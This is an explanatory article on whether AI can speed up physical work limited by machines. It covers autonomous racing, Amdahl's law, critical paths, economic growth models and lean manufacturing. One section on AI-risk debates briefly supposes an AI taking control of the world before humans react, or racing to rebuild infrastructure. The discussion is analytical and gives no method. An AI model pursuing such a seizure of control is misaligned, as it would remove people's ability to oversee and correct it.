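# Can AI outperform humans when physical machines set the limit?

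## What it means for hardware to be the limit

Equipment and materials limit how quickly many physical tasks can be done. A truck has a top speed, a crane lifts one load at a time, and concrete needs days to harden. Artificial intelligence (AI) can greatly shorten the thinking that goes into such tasks, but how much it can shorten the tasks themselves is a separate question. Researchers have studied that question piecemeal in motor racing, freight, construction, manufacturing and robotics, and it also matters for forecasts of how quickly advanced AI could change the world.

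In a comparison on *fixed hardware*, a human and an AI use the same machine and only the control or planning differs. In November 2025, the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat and an AI system drove the same model of car around the Yas Marina Circuit in Abu Dhabi, at an event of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), a competition for driverless cars. Kvyat's lap took 57.5 seconds and the AI's, using software written by a team at the Technical University of Munich, took 59.13 (TUM, 2025). The AI started ten seconds ahead to keep the cars out of each other's way, since the test was of the fastest lap and not of who finished first (A2RL, 2025). The Independent pictured the AI version of the car, a Super Formula SF23, beside a standard one. The AI version carries sensors and a computer where a driver would sit, but the cars are similar enough to treat this as a comparison on fixed hardware.

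Kvyat had just shown that better driving could cut at least 1.6 seconds from the AI's lap. AI drivers had been losing time on some quite basic skills. In The Race's *Everything we learned from A2RL's 2025 Abu Dhabi return* (2025), the league's technical director, Nicola Palarchi, says that many teams made their biggest gain over the previous year by learning to hold full throttle on the straights, where steering above 200 km/h takes very fine control. Other teams gained in braking and cornering, and Palarchi thought humans might still have the edge in acceleration. None of these improvements requires a new engine, and the gap has continued to shrink. NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026) reports that the best AI lap in testing at Imola, in Italy, was within 0.85 seconds of a human benchmark. However good the driver, though, the car's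 physical limits would still rule out a ten-second lap of Yas Marina.

### Physical floor, slack and binding constraint

The *physical floor* of a task is the least time it can take with given machines, materials and rules, if every decision is perfect. For a racing car, the floor depends heavily on the tyres, which can push the car only so hard forwards or sideways before they slide.

Engineers can estimate it. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, describe how the Munich team did so for the league's first season. They began with a detailed model of the vehicle and derived from it the greatest acceleration the car can reach in each direction, which changes with its speed and with the vertical load on it. They then divided the track into a grid and gave each cell a multiplier for local grip, since grip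 on a single circuit commonly varies by 50 per cent. For sideways acceleration the limit at any point is

a_max = θ × ã_max(v, a_z)

where ã_max is the model's general limit at speed v and vertical acceleration a_z, and θ is the multiplier for that cell. An optimiser then finds, before the race, the line around the track that takes the least time without breaking any of these limits.

The computed lap time is the minimum for the model, but only approximately the minimum for the car. The team refined its multipliers using track data and post-run analysis, and the multipliers also account for how well the software can use the available grip. If a team sets them cautiously, the computed lap will be slower than the car could manage.

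*Slack* is the gap between the time a task takes now and its physical floor. Kvyat's lap shows that the floor on that day was 57.5 seconds or lower, so the AI's slack was at least 1.6 seconds, or just under 3 per cent of its lap. Kvyat's own slack is unknown, because comparing two drivers only gives a minimum for the slower one's slack. The floor also depends on the set-up, so softer tyres, a resurfaced track or different engine rules would change it.

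A *binding constraint* is the only factor whose improvement would improve the result. In a hypothetical quarry, the loader can fill six trucks an hour and the trucks can haul away ten loads an hour, so the quarry ships six loads an hour. More trucks, faster trucks or more skilled drivers would not increase output, because the loader is the binding constraint. A second loader would raise output to ten loads an hour. The trucks would then be the constraint, and a third loader would waste money.

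The limit on a racing lap is less clear-cut than in the quarry. While the AI can still drive better, improving either its driving or the tyres would cut its lap time, so neither is binding in the strict sense. The car becomes the only thing worth improving once the AI drives the fastest lap the car allows. People often call a task "limited by hardware" well before that point, just because a machine does the visible work.

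### Three separate questions

Whether AI can beat people at this kind of task is three separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

One question is whether AI can control a single machine better. The gain cannot exceed the machine's unused capacity, which may be larger than it looks. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) compared routes for a small driverless car in a student competition where many teams follow the middle of the track. Taking a racing line instead could cut the same car's lap time by about 9.8 per cent, or two seconds. Competitions with standard cars isolate this kind of gain. *A2RL holds Europe's first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026) reports that every team in that race had identical hardware, so differences in performance came down to software.

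Another question is whether AI can better plan the work of many machines and steps. Here time is lost between machines, when a truck queues at a loading bay, a crew waits for late steel, or a finished part sits for two days before the next operation. Even if every driver and operator on a site worked perfectly, the job could still run at half its possible pace. The limit that matters is the shortest time the whole job could take, which nobody can find by timing one machine.

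The remaining question is whether AI can provide better machines, or more of them. Better control and planning can cut wasted time, but only new hardware can reduce the minimum time that the machines allow. A second truck halves the time needed to move a large pile of gravel, but it does not deliver any single load sooner. A faster truck shortens both times. AI might help by designing the faster truck, or by running factories and robots that build more factories and robots, a feedback loop that some forecasters call an industrial explosion.

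Kvyat's lead over the AI is evidence only about control. It doesn't show how many empty miles a freight company's trucks drive or how long a better truck would take to develop.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing, based on the work of Gene Amdahl at IBM, shows how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. Amdahl (1967) argued that linking many processors together could not keep making computers faster. He estimated that housekeeping, the work of managing data, made up 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs, and that these most likely had to run one after another. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping would therefore limit the whole computer to between five and seven times its sequential speed, no matter how many processors shared the other work. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on speeding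 up the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The speedup is the old time divided by the new time. It depends on f, the fraction of the old time that an improvement affects, and s, the number of times faster that fraction becomes. If the old time is 1, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f, and the improved part takes f/s instead of f. The new time is therefore (1 − f) + f/s, and the speedup is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

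As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Hill and Marty calculate the speedup for a program in which 99 per cent of the work can run in parallel. It runs 14 times faster with 16 processors and 72 times faster with 256. With 1,024 it runs only 91 times faster, and no number of processors would make it 100 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to any job whose parts are done one after another. A hypothetical 100-day job might have 20 days of thinking, 50 of waiting and coordination, and 30 of machine work.

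| Change, each added to the ones above | Days left | Speedup over the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 80 | 1.25 |
| Waiting and coordination disappear | 30 | 3.3 |
| Machines run twice as fast | 15 | 6.7 |

Making the thinking ten times faster shortens the job to 82 days, only two days longer than with instant thinking. Removing the 50 days of waiting saves the most time. With instant thinking and no waiting, the job takes 30 days, the physical minimum with the existing machines, so the original schedule held 70 days of slack. Faster machines lower that minimum to 15 days.

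The example assumes that all of the waiting can be eliminated. If 20 of the 50 days were spent waiting for concrete to harden, no planner could remove them, and the minimum would be 50 days instead of 30. Much of the disagreement over how far AI can speed up physical work is about what the waiting consists of.

The order of the changes also affects how much each one seems to help. Doubling the speed of the machines at the start would have cut the job from 100 days to 85, a speedup of 1.18. Once the thinking and waiting are gone, the same doubling cuts the remaining time in half. As AI takes over planning, machine work makes up a growing share of what is left, so better hardware becomes more valuable.

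A limit on how soon one job can end does not necessarily limit how much work gets done. Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. In a note printed with a 2007 reissue of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on larger problems the sequential share can become negligible, and large numbers of processors then work very efficiently. In a roughly similar way, a builder with fifty houses can send the crew to the next slab while one hardens. Each house still takes as long to build, but the firm finishes many more in a year than if the crew waited.

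### The critical path

The law also assumes that the parts of a job come one after another, but on most projects some of them overlap. Planners therefore look for the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Best Practice 6*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, explains that this chain sets a project's minimum duration. Here is an invented building job with four steps.

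| Step | Days | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| A. Pour the floor slab and let it harden | 12 | – |
| B. Make the wall frames in a workshop | 5 | – |
| C. Put up the walls | 6 | A and B |
| D. Put on the roof | 4 | C |

The chain of tasks through the slab (A, C, D) takes 22 days and the chain through the workshop (B, C, D) takes 15, so the house takes 22 days. Suppose an AI-run workshop makes the frames in one day instead of five. The frames then sit for eleven days until the slab is hard, and the house still takes 22 days. Carelessly applying Amdahl's law to the 27 days of work in the table would give a speedup of up to 1.23 from faster frames, when there is actually no speedup.

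Step B has seven days of total float, the time a step can slip before it delays the end of the project. Steps A, C and D have none. GAO notes that when a schedule has no fixed dates, a delay in any step without float delays the finish day for day. Some schedulers also call float slack, as GAO's *Ten Best Practices* does. Float is different from the distance between a job and its physical floor, because a project can run exactly at its floor and still contain steps with plenty of float.

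The builder can save time on the slab (step A), which takes twelve days, most of them for hardening. The construction manual *Total Float* gives concrete as the common example of a mandatory wait, with several days to several weeks between placing it and stripping the forms. A quicker-setting mix that cut step A from twelve days to four would save seven days rather than eight, because the 15-day workshop chain would then be the longest. If the mix cut step A to five days, both chains would take 15 days and both would be critical. A Carnegie Mellon University textbook notes that a project can have more than one critical path, and that a delay on any of them could delay the whole project. To finish earlier, the builder would then have to shorten both chains or a step they share.

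In its simplest form, the method ignores how many machines or workers are available. Carnegie Mellon University describes the usual remedy, which is to write a shortage into the plan as though it were a rule about order. If two houses share one crane, the planner draws an arrow from the walls of the first house to the walls of the second. That arrow exists only because there is one crane. A better plan might reverse it or fill the wait with other work, and a second crane would remove it. The arrow from a house's slab to its walls would remain however many cranes there were, because the walls rest on the slab.

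### The question in debates on AI risk

Writers on AI risk took up the subject because the speed at which a very capable AI could change the physical world affects how long people would have to respond. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala observes that an AI able to take control of the world before any human can react would call for a very different approach from one whose abilities grow over decades. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a fast leap was possible. Others answered that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Sotala grants that prediction has limits, but replies that humans may be far from them. Anyone who doubts that machines would slow an AI down can similarly reply that a port or building site can only work so fast, but people may be running it well below that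 speed. If they are already close to it, an AI trying to rebuild the port would need new machines, and people would have at least as long to react as those machines took to make.

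## The view that machines set the ceiling

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress requires only more intelligence. In his blog post *Thinkism*, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet one day in February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

The post replies to people who expect a singularity, a point at which self-improving AI makes technology advance too quickly for anyone to foresee the results. Kelly quotes one of their scenarios, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and needs only a few more hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly objects that nobody can deduce how a cell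 ages, or how to run a fusion reactor, just from reading what scientists have already published. Somebody has to do experiments, and an experiment on a living cell can't run faster than the processes in the cell. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

An AI might simulate the cell instead. Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Researchers then have to check the simulation against a real cell, and the check can go only as fast as that cell does.

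One step of the 2045 scenario has more or less happened. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes. Consistent with Kelly's argument, it learned to do so from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and self-assembling nanotechnology did not follow within a week.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science but doesn't estimate by how much. The time one experiment takes may have a physical minimum, but a laboratory could still run fewer experiments or run them at the same time. Suppose a laboratory plans ten trials of 90 days each, one after another, which would take 900 days. An AI that chose the trials better might need only four, which would take 360 days. If no trial depended on the result of another, a laboratory with ten incubators could run all ten in 90 days. Finishing in under 90 days would require a faster way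 to measure the same thing. Kelly makes a good case that such physical minimums exist, but not that scientists already work close to them.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, took a similar position in a 2017 essay arguing that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agrees that a system can improve itself, but says this usually doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. His argument applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to science.

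In a series of tweets in March 2026, Chollet also claimed that intelligence itself has an upper limit. He described it as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. Raising it, he said, is like making a ball rounder, and a ball that is already quite round can't get much rounder. He granted that individual people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these advantages from external tools.

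If the environment is the bottleneck on a building site, even a perfect planner has to wait for the concrete to set. If human intelligence is already close to the best possible, an experienced site manager's schedule should be too, and an AI could save little time even on the parts that don't involve waiting. The claim about human intelligence is much easier to test, because for many planning problems a computer can find the best schedule, or prove a limit on how good any schedule could be, and compare the manager's schedule with that.

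*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers Chollet's 2017 essay almost line by line. Yudkowsky says that no major technical writer on the subject thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its environment, and that the question is how much more a better mind could do in the same environment. He argues that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and played far better than any human, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations.

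The air conditioner is a good argument against treating today's physical limits as permanent, since a new principle can make a new machine possible. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker argument against Kelly because it could play practice games as fast as its computers ran, and the rules of Go determined exactly what each move would do. Physical tests are much slower. For example, nobody can pour and test a million concrete slabs in three days.

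### How close people already are to the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, ask how much room there is above human performance, and their thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". In slides that share the title of their joint paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A chess player can see everything relevant on the board but can't calculate far enough ahead, so a faster calculator wins. A medical researcher often lacks facts that nobody has yet collected, a point Kelly also makes.

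They also made predictions that others can check. In the paper they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither task involves heavy machinery, but if people proved to be far from the limit at these tasks, it would be harder to assume that they are near it at running a port.

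*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was on average more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, with about 92 seconds for each reply, and its 4.1-percentage-point lead over the coached debaters collapsed. Most of the AI's advantage evidently came from how much it could write in the time. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since the best human debaters seem to be about as good as the AI at choosing what to say in a short message. It also shows that an AI can win by a clear margin without being much better at what people think of as the skill. An AI operating a crane couldn't gain a similar advantage, because however fast it thinks, it still has to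 move the load at the crane's speed.

Forecasting is less settled. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rates forecasters on a rough scale where GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best AI systems score about 30, professional human forecasters about 35, and the best human team perhaps 40 to 50. The essay discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on American football and film revenues, which Reeves takes as a sign that little predictability is left to find. The essay argues in response that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain, and that good forecasters do much better on world events.

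The essay then estimates the best score an AI could reach by assuming its lead over people will be as large as some earlier advance. The estimates range from 56 to 85. For an event that will happen, and that a good prediction market puts at 50 per cent, such an AI would forecast between 54 and 62 per cent. The author calls much of this napkin maths, and gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will end up far beyond the best people. Even if AI does get that far ahead, the improvement on a single forecast would be modest.

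Chess shows how hard it is to tell how far the best humans are from the limit. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the human to regain the advantage. According to the essay, machines can now give away about 2.4 pawns. The best players of 1997 were therefore at least that far from perfect play, but nobody could have measured the gap until something played better. Likewise, nobody can measure how far Kvyat's lap at Yas Marina was from the limit until something drives a faster one.

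Physical work includes both tasks limited by the machine and tasks limited by planning. In motor racing, tyre grip limits lap times however well anyone drives. Planning deliveries is more like chess, because the dispatcher knows the addresses and the difficulty lies in searching through the possible routes. A truck with 20 stops can make them in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Whether "most tasks aren't like chess" is true of a freight company depends on how much of its cost comes from driving and how much from choosing where to drive.

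Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change because people and organisations take time to adopt a technology. Their examples include self-driving cars, which took decades, and electric power, which required factories to reorganise. These delays can last as long as any physical limit, but they are slack rather than part of the physical floor. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the thesis as a causal account of how AI and society interact, rather than any specific impact. One failed prediction about forecasting or persuasion would therefore leave most of the thesis intact, but it would weaken the part about human performance, which matters for a ceiling.

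### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu give the claim that machines set the ceiling an exact economic form. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers the rest. The physical sector includes highly skilled work such as surgery, because the surgeon has to be there. They argue that intelligence can at best make physical work as efficient as possible. In a car factory, for example, smarter controllers can raise output and reduce scrap, but only within mechanical and safety limits.

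They combine the two sectors with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. In its simplest form it is

Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is total output, P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on physical work. The number r determines how easily one sector can stand in for the other, which economists express as the *elasticity of substitution*:

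σ = 1/(1 − r)

If physical work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to intelligence, firms use about σ per cent less of it for each unit of intelligence. When r is below zero, σ is below one and the two sectors are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. Kording and Marinescu assume this in their main case.

The ceiling follows in two steps. If r is negative, I^r gets smaller as I gets larger. With r = −1, for instance, I^r is simply 1/I. As I grows without limit, the term (1 − a)I^r therefore shrinks to nothing, and

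Y → [aP^r]^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × P

With a = 0.5, r = −1 and P = 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/I). Output is 1 when intelligence is 1, 1.33 when it is 2, 1.82 when it is 10, and 1.98 when it is 100. Even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. Going from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 adds 0.33 to output, while going from 10 to 11 adds 0.015, which is what Kording and Marinescu mean by *intelligence saturation*. In this case the formula is identical to Amdahl's law with half of the work speeding up.

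The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. These are the values for a = 0.5 and P = 1:

| Elasticity (σ) | r | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no ceiling |

Kording and Marinescu used an existing estimate for the elasticity between physical work and intelligence rather than measuring it themselves. The estimate, by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, is of the elasticity between labour and capital in manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the range from that work as 0.5 to 0.7. Across that range, the ceiling in the table rises from 2 to 5. The estimate may also not apply to physical work and intelligence, because a factory worker supplies both. How easily machines can replace workers is therefore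 a poor guide to how easily judgement can replace machinery.

Kording and Marinescu offer indirect evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, each additional researcher contributes less to science, and the collapse in the price of computing raised economic growth only moderately. All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the thinking and computers followed their instructions. It makes a low elasticity plausible but does little to narrow the range of 0.3 to 0.9.

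The formula also gives a ceiling only for a fixed P. In the example, with unlimited intelligence, doubling the physical sector raises output from 2 to 4. More generally, once intelligence is abundant, output grows as fast as physical capacity. Adding 10 per cent to P increases output by less than 5 per cent at the start, when P and I are both 1, but by the full 10 per cent when intelligence is unlimited.

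P can grow in this model even without robots. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones, and Kording and Marinescu find that investment in physical capital then makes those workers more productive. They assume that AI replaces people much less easily in physical work, since robots have improved far more slowly than software. If AI learned to run robots well, or to build them, P would rise along with I and output would no longer level off. Some physical tasks might also disappear, as when a video call replaces a business trip, which Kording and Marinescu treat as a rise in the elasticity.

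In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, the path of wages depends heavily on how easily one sector's output can substitute for the other's. When the stock of AI capital doubles every six months and the sectors are complements, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector. When the sectors are substitutes, wages can keep rising without limit after full automation, even though physical production stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists and AI experts disagree about the future largely because economists think of the sectors as complements and AI experts think of them as substitutes.

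### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use the same kind of formula but divide the economy into many tasks. A firm can do each task with workers or machines and picks whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from workers to machines. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.3 in the main version. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still be no greater than the output of the remaining task, which Jones and Tonetti call a weak link.

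*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI is taking over such choices too, so the longest-lasting weak links may be manual tasks.

The model builds on an analysis of past growth, which used data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 and shorter or separate series for five industries. No statistical agency records what share of tasks firms had automated in each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They call this a "heroic measurement". They also assumed that the tasks firms automate next have higher labour costs than average.

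Their main equation divides the growth of total factor productivity, meaning growth in output that more workers or more machines cannot explain:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' yearly lead)

The baseline is the rate at which workers and everything else improve. The lead is how much faster machines improve than workers. In private business, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, the baseline was about −0.1 per cent and capital's share was 0.35. Subtracting the baseline from productivity growth and dividing by capital's share gives a lead of 1.3/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points a year. The assumption about labour costs makes this a minimum. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not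 have happened.

These results are a problem for anyone who cites the paper as proof that machines set the ceiling, because in its model people are the slow factor and machines improve quickly. Physical tasks hold growth back in the model for as long as people have to do them. However, the category "machines" includes computers. Productivity grew by 12.8 per cent a year in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, against 1.7 per cent in motor vehicles, so an average lead of three or four points may be a poor guide to cranes.

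One formula from the paper shows how the ceiling moves as automation spreads. Suppose that all workers are equally productive at every task, and that machines can do an unlimited amount of every automated task. If β is the share of tasks automated, output relative to an economy with no automation is

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

This assumes that workers who lose one task move to the tasks that remain. If they couldn't move, the exponent would be σ/(1 − σ), which is much smaller. With σ = 0.3, the two versions give:

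| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if workers move | Ceiling if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 720 | 7.2 |

The difference matters for physical work. A hospital that automates its paperwork can move staff to the wards, but a port with only one crane can't make it lift faster by reassigning its clerks. When a machine limits output, the right-hand column is closer to the truth until another machine is added.

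In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research produces ideas that make further automation worthwhile. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the fast scenario, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has done. Growth then explodes, and the model gives infinite income in about 2060. Nobody expects infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the model breaks down. Growth accelerates in both scenarios, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

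These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which says they may change. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the machines' lead at five points or more, measured slightly differently, while the March draft puts it at three or more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written between the two drafts, quotes an earlier forecast that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

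The best evidence for a low elasticity is the history of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that the share rose. But Jones and Tonetti's figures end before most of the recent boom in data centres, and the computers they cover could not do most of the jobs that AI can now do, so a low elasticity for calculation may not apply to a system that can run a warehouse.

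Coey finds the historical half of the paper reasonable but thinks the forecasts leave out much of what is distinctive about AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them up. If waiting for concrete to harden delays every building project, firms will spend more on developing a quicker-setting mix than on better scheduling software. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research produces better AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey suggests adding both and doubts that numbers estimated from the last forty years or more will hold as AI changes how scientists work.

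Of these objections, directed research is the most relevant to physical work, because it would raise P where P is scarcest. Digital workers would help less, since software that does an engineer's job still can't lay a pipe. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. None of the suggestions includes a growth rate to compare with 2.5 per cent.

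Much of the disagreement over growth is about when robots will be able to do general human work. Someone who expects that by about 2030 can use Jones and Tonetti's equations, keep the elasticity at 0.3, and get a far earlier acceleration than in the slow scenario, because people would stop being the weak links. Growth in output would then depend on how fast the slowest input could expand, whether that was the robots, their factories, or the energy and materials to run them. We can't estimate that rate from the historical data, because people did a large share of the work in every year since 1950.

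## The view that planning and process hold the larger gains

Many products are slow to arrive because, most of the time, nobody is working on them. This is a simpler reason than the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. If a part waits nine hours for a machine and then spends an hour on it, a planner who got rid of the waiting would finish the part in one hour instead of ten, without speeding up the machine.

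James Womack and Daniel Jones traced an extreme case, a can of cola, from the mine to the shopper. *Seeing the Whole Value Stream* (Lean Enterprise Institute, 2011) summarises their result. The can has only three parts, but it took 319 days to pass through nine facilities belonging to six companies in four countries. The activities that created value for the customer took three hours, or 0.04 per cent of the time.

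Some of the other 99.96 per cent is unavoidable, because ore and metal have to travel between countries and the three hours exclude transport. In *Lean Thinking*, Womack and Jones (1996) distinguish steps a firm could drop at once from steps that add no value but that present technology requires, such as inspecting welds. The shortest physically possible time to make and deliver the can is therefore well above three hours, and could be weeks if the metal goes by sea. But some of the delay had no physical cause. Jones told strategy+business about a can that sat on pallets at the bottler's for five weeks and in the back rooms of Tesco, the British supermarket chain, for another 21 days.

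### Little's law and queues

A result that John Little proved in 1961 connects the time a product takes with the amount of stock lying around:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number that enter per day, and W is the average number of days each one stays. The law holds for any system that is stable over the long run. If a supply chain sells 1,000 cans a day and each takes 319 days to pass through it, the chain holds enough material for 319,000 cans. Cutting the time to 30 days would reduce that to 30,000. The firms would need less money and warehouse space, and could respond sooner when customers wanted something else, but the shorter time would not by itself raise output above 1,000 cans a day.

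Much of the waiting happens in front of busy machines. *Utilisation*, written u, is the share of available time in which a machine is working. In the simplest model of a queue, one machine takes jobs in the order they arrive, and both the arrivals and the lengths of the jobs are random. (Strictly, the gaps between arrivals and the job lengths each follow an exponential distribution.) If the average job takes a time s, the average wait before a job starts is

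wait = u/(1 − u) × s

The formula follows from Little's law, which gives the average number of jobs at the machine as λ × (wait + s). On average, a new job finds that many ahead of it, and each needs a further time s. This includes the job already on the machine, because with exponential lengths the time a job has already taken doesn't change how much longer it is expected to take. The wait is therefore λ × (wait + s) × s. Since λ × s is the utilisation, u, wait = u × (wait + s), which rearranges to the formula above.

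| Utilisation | Average wait, in service times | Wait plus service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 |

At 90 per cent utilisation, a one-hour job takes ten hours including the wait, like the part at the start of this section. Raising utilisation from 80 to 90 per cent gets an eighth more work out of the machine but doubles the time each job takes.

A faster machine would shorten the queue too. If it did each job in half an hour, its utilisation would fall from 90 to 45 per cent, and the average job would take about 55 minutes, including the wait, instead of ten hours. Better hardware can therefore save a lot of time even when a product spends nearly all its time waiting, so the three hours out of 319 days aren't evidence that machines hardly matter.

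Planning can get a similar result with the old machine. Jobs queue because their arrivals and lengths are irregular. If every job took exactly the same time, the average wait would halve. If each job also arrived just as the machine became free, no job would wait, even with the machine busy close to 100 per cent of the time.

Preventing errors helps in the same way. Suppose a machine would be busy 72 per cent of the time if every run succeeded, but one run in five fails and has to be repeated. Each good piece then takes 1.25 runs on average, which raises the machine's utilisation to 90 per cent and more than triples the average wait, from 2.6 service times to 9.

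### Order and overlap

Changing the order of the work can save time even when nothing is random. For example, a workshop might have two jobs that each need cutting and then painting. Job A needs one hour of cutting and five of painting, and job B needs five of cutting and one of painting. If the workshop cuts B first, the painter waits five hours and both jobs are finished after eleven. If it cuts A first, the painter works on A while the cutter works on B, and both jobs are finished after seven. The best order is easy to find with two jobs, but ten jobs can go in 3.6 million orders, and with several machines the best one is often hard to find, as it is in planning delivery routes.

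Factories also lose time by moving parts in large lots. Shingo's *A Revolution in Manufacturing* (2019 edition) distinguishes between parts that wait because their whole lot is queued behind another and parts that wait while the machine processes the rest of their own lot. A lot of 100 parts that goes through three machines, each taking one minute per part, takes 300 minutes if workers move the lot only when every part is done. It takes 102 minutes if they pass each part on as soon as it is finished, because the machines can then work in parallel.

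Womack and Jones report that Henry Ford cut the effort needed to assemble a Model T by 90 per cent in the autumn of 1913 by making the work flow continuously. His method depended on making huge numbers of identical cars. A factory that makes many different products has to keep resetting its machines, and small lots are very expensive when each reset takes hours.

### Changeovers at Toyota

A car-body press stamps sheet metal with a heavy shaped tool called a die, which the crew has to change before the press can make a different panel. Quality Digest calculates that if a changeover takes eight hours and each item takes one minute to make, each item uses 5.8 minutes of machine time in a lot of 100 and 1.048 minutes in a lot of 10,000. Factories therefore made thousands of panels at a time and stored them. By the same arithmetic, a three-minute changeover would cut the machine time per item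 in a lot of 100 to 1.03 minutes.

The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo, who taught and advised at Toyota, divided a changeover into internal work, such as lifting out the old die, which the crew can do only while the machine is stopped, and external work, such as fetching the next die, which it can do while the machine is running. In his method, the crew first moves all the external work out of the stoppage, then finds ways to turn internal work into external work, and finally streamlines whatever is left. In project planning terms, the method takes steps off the critical path.

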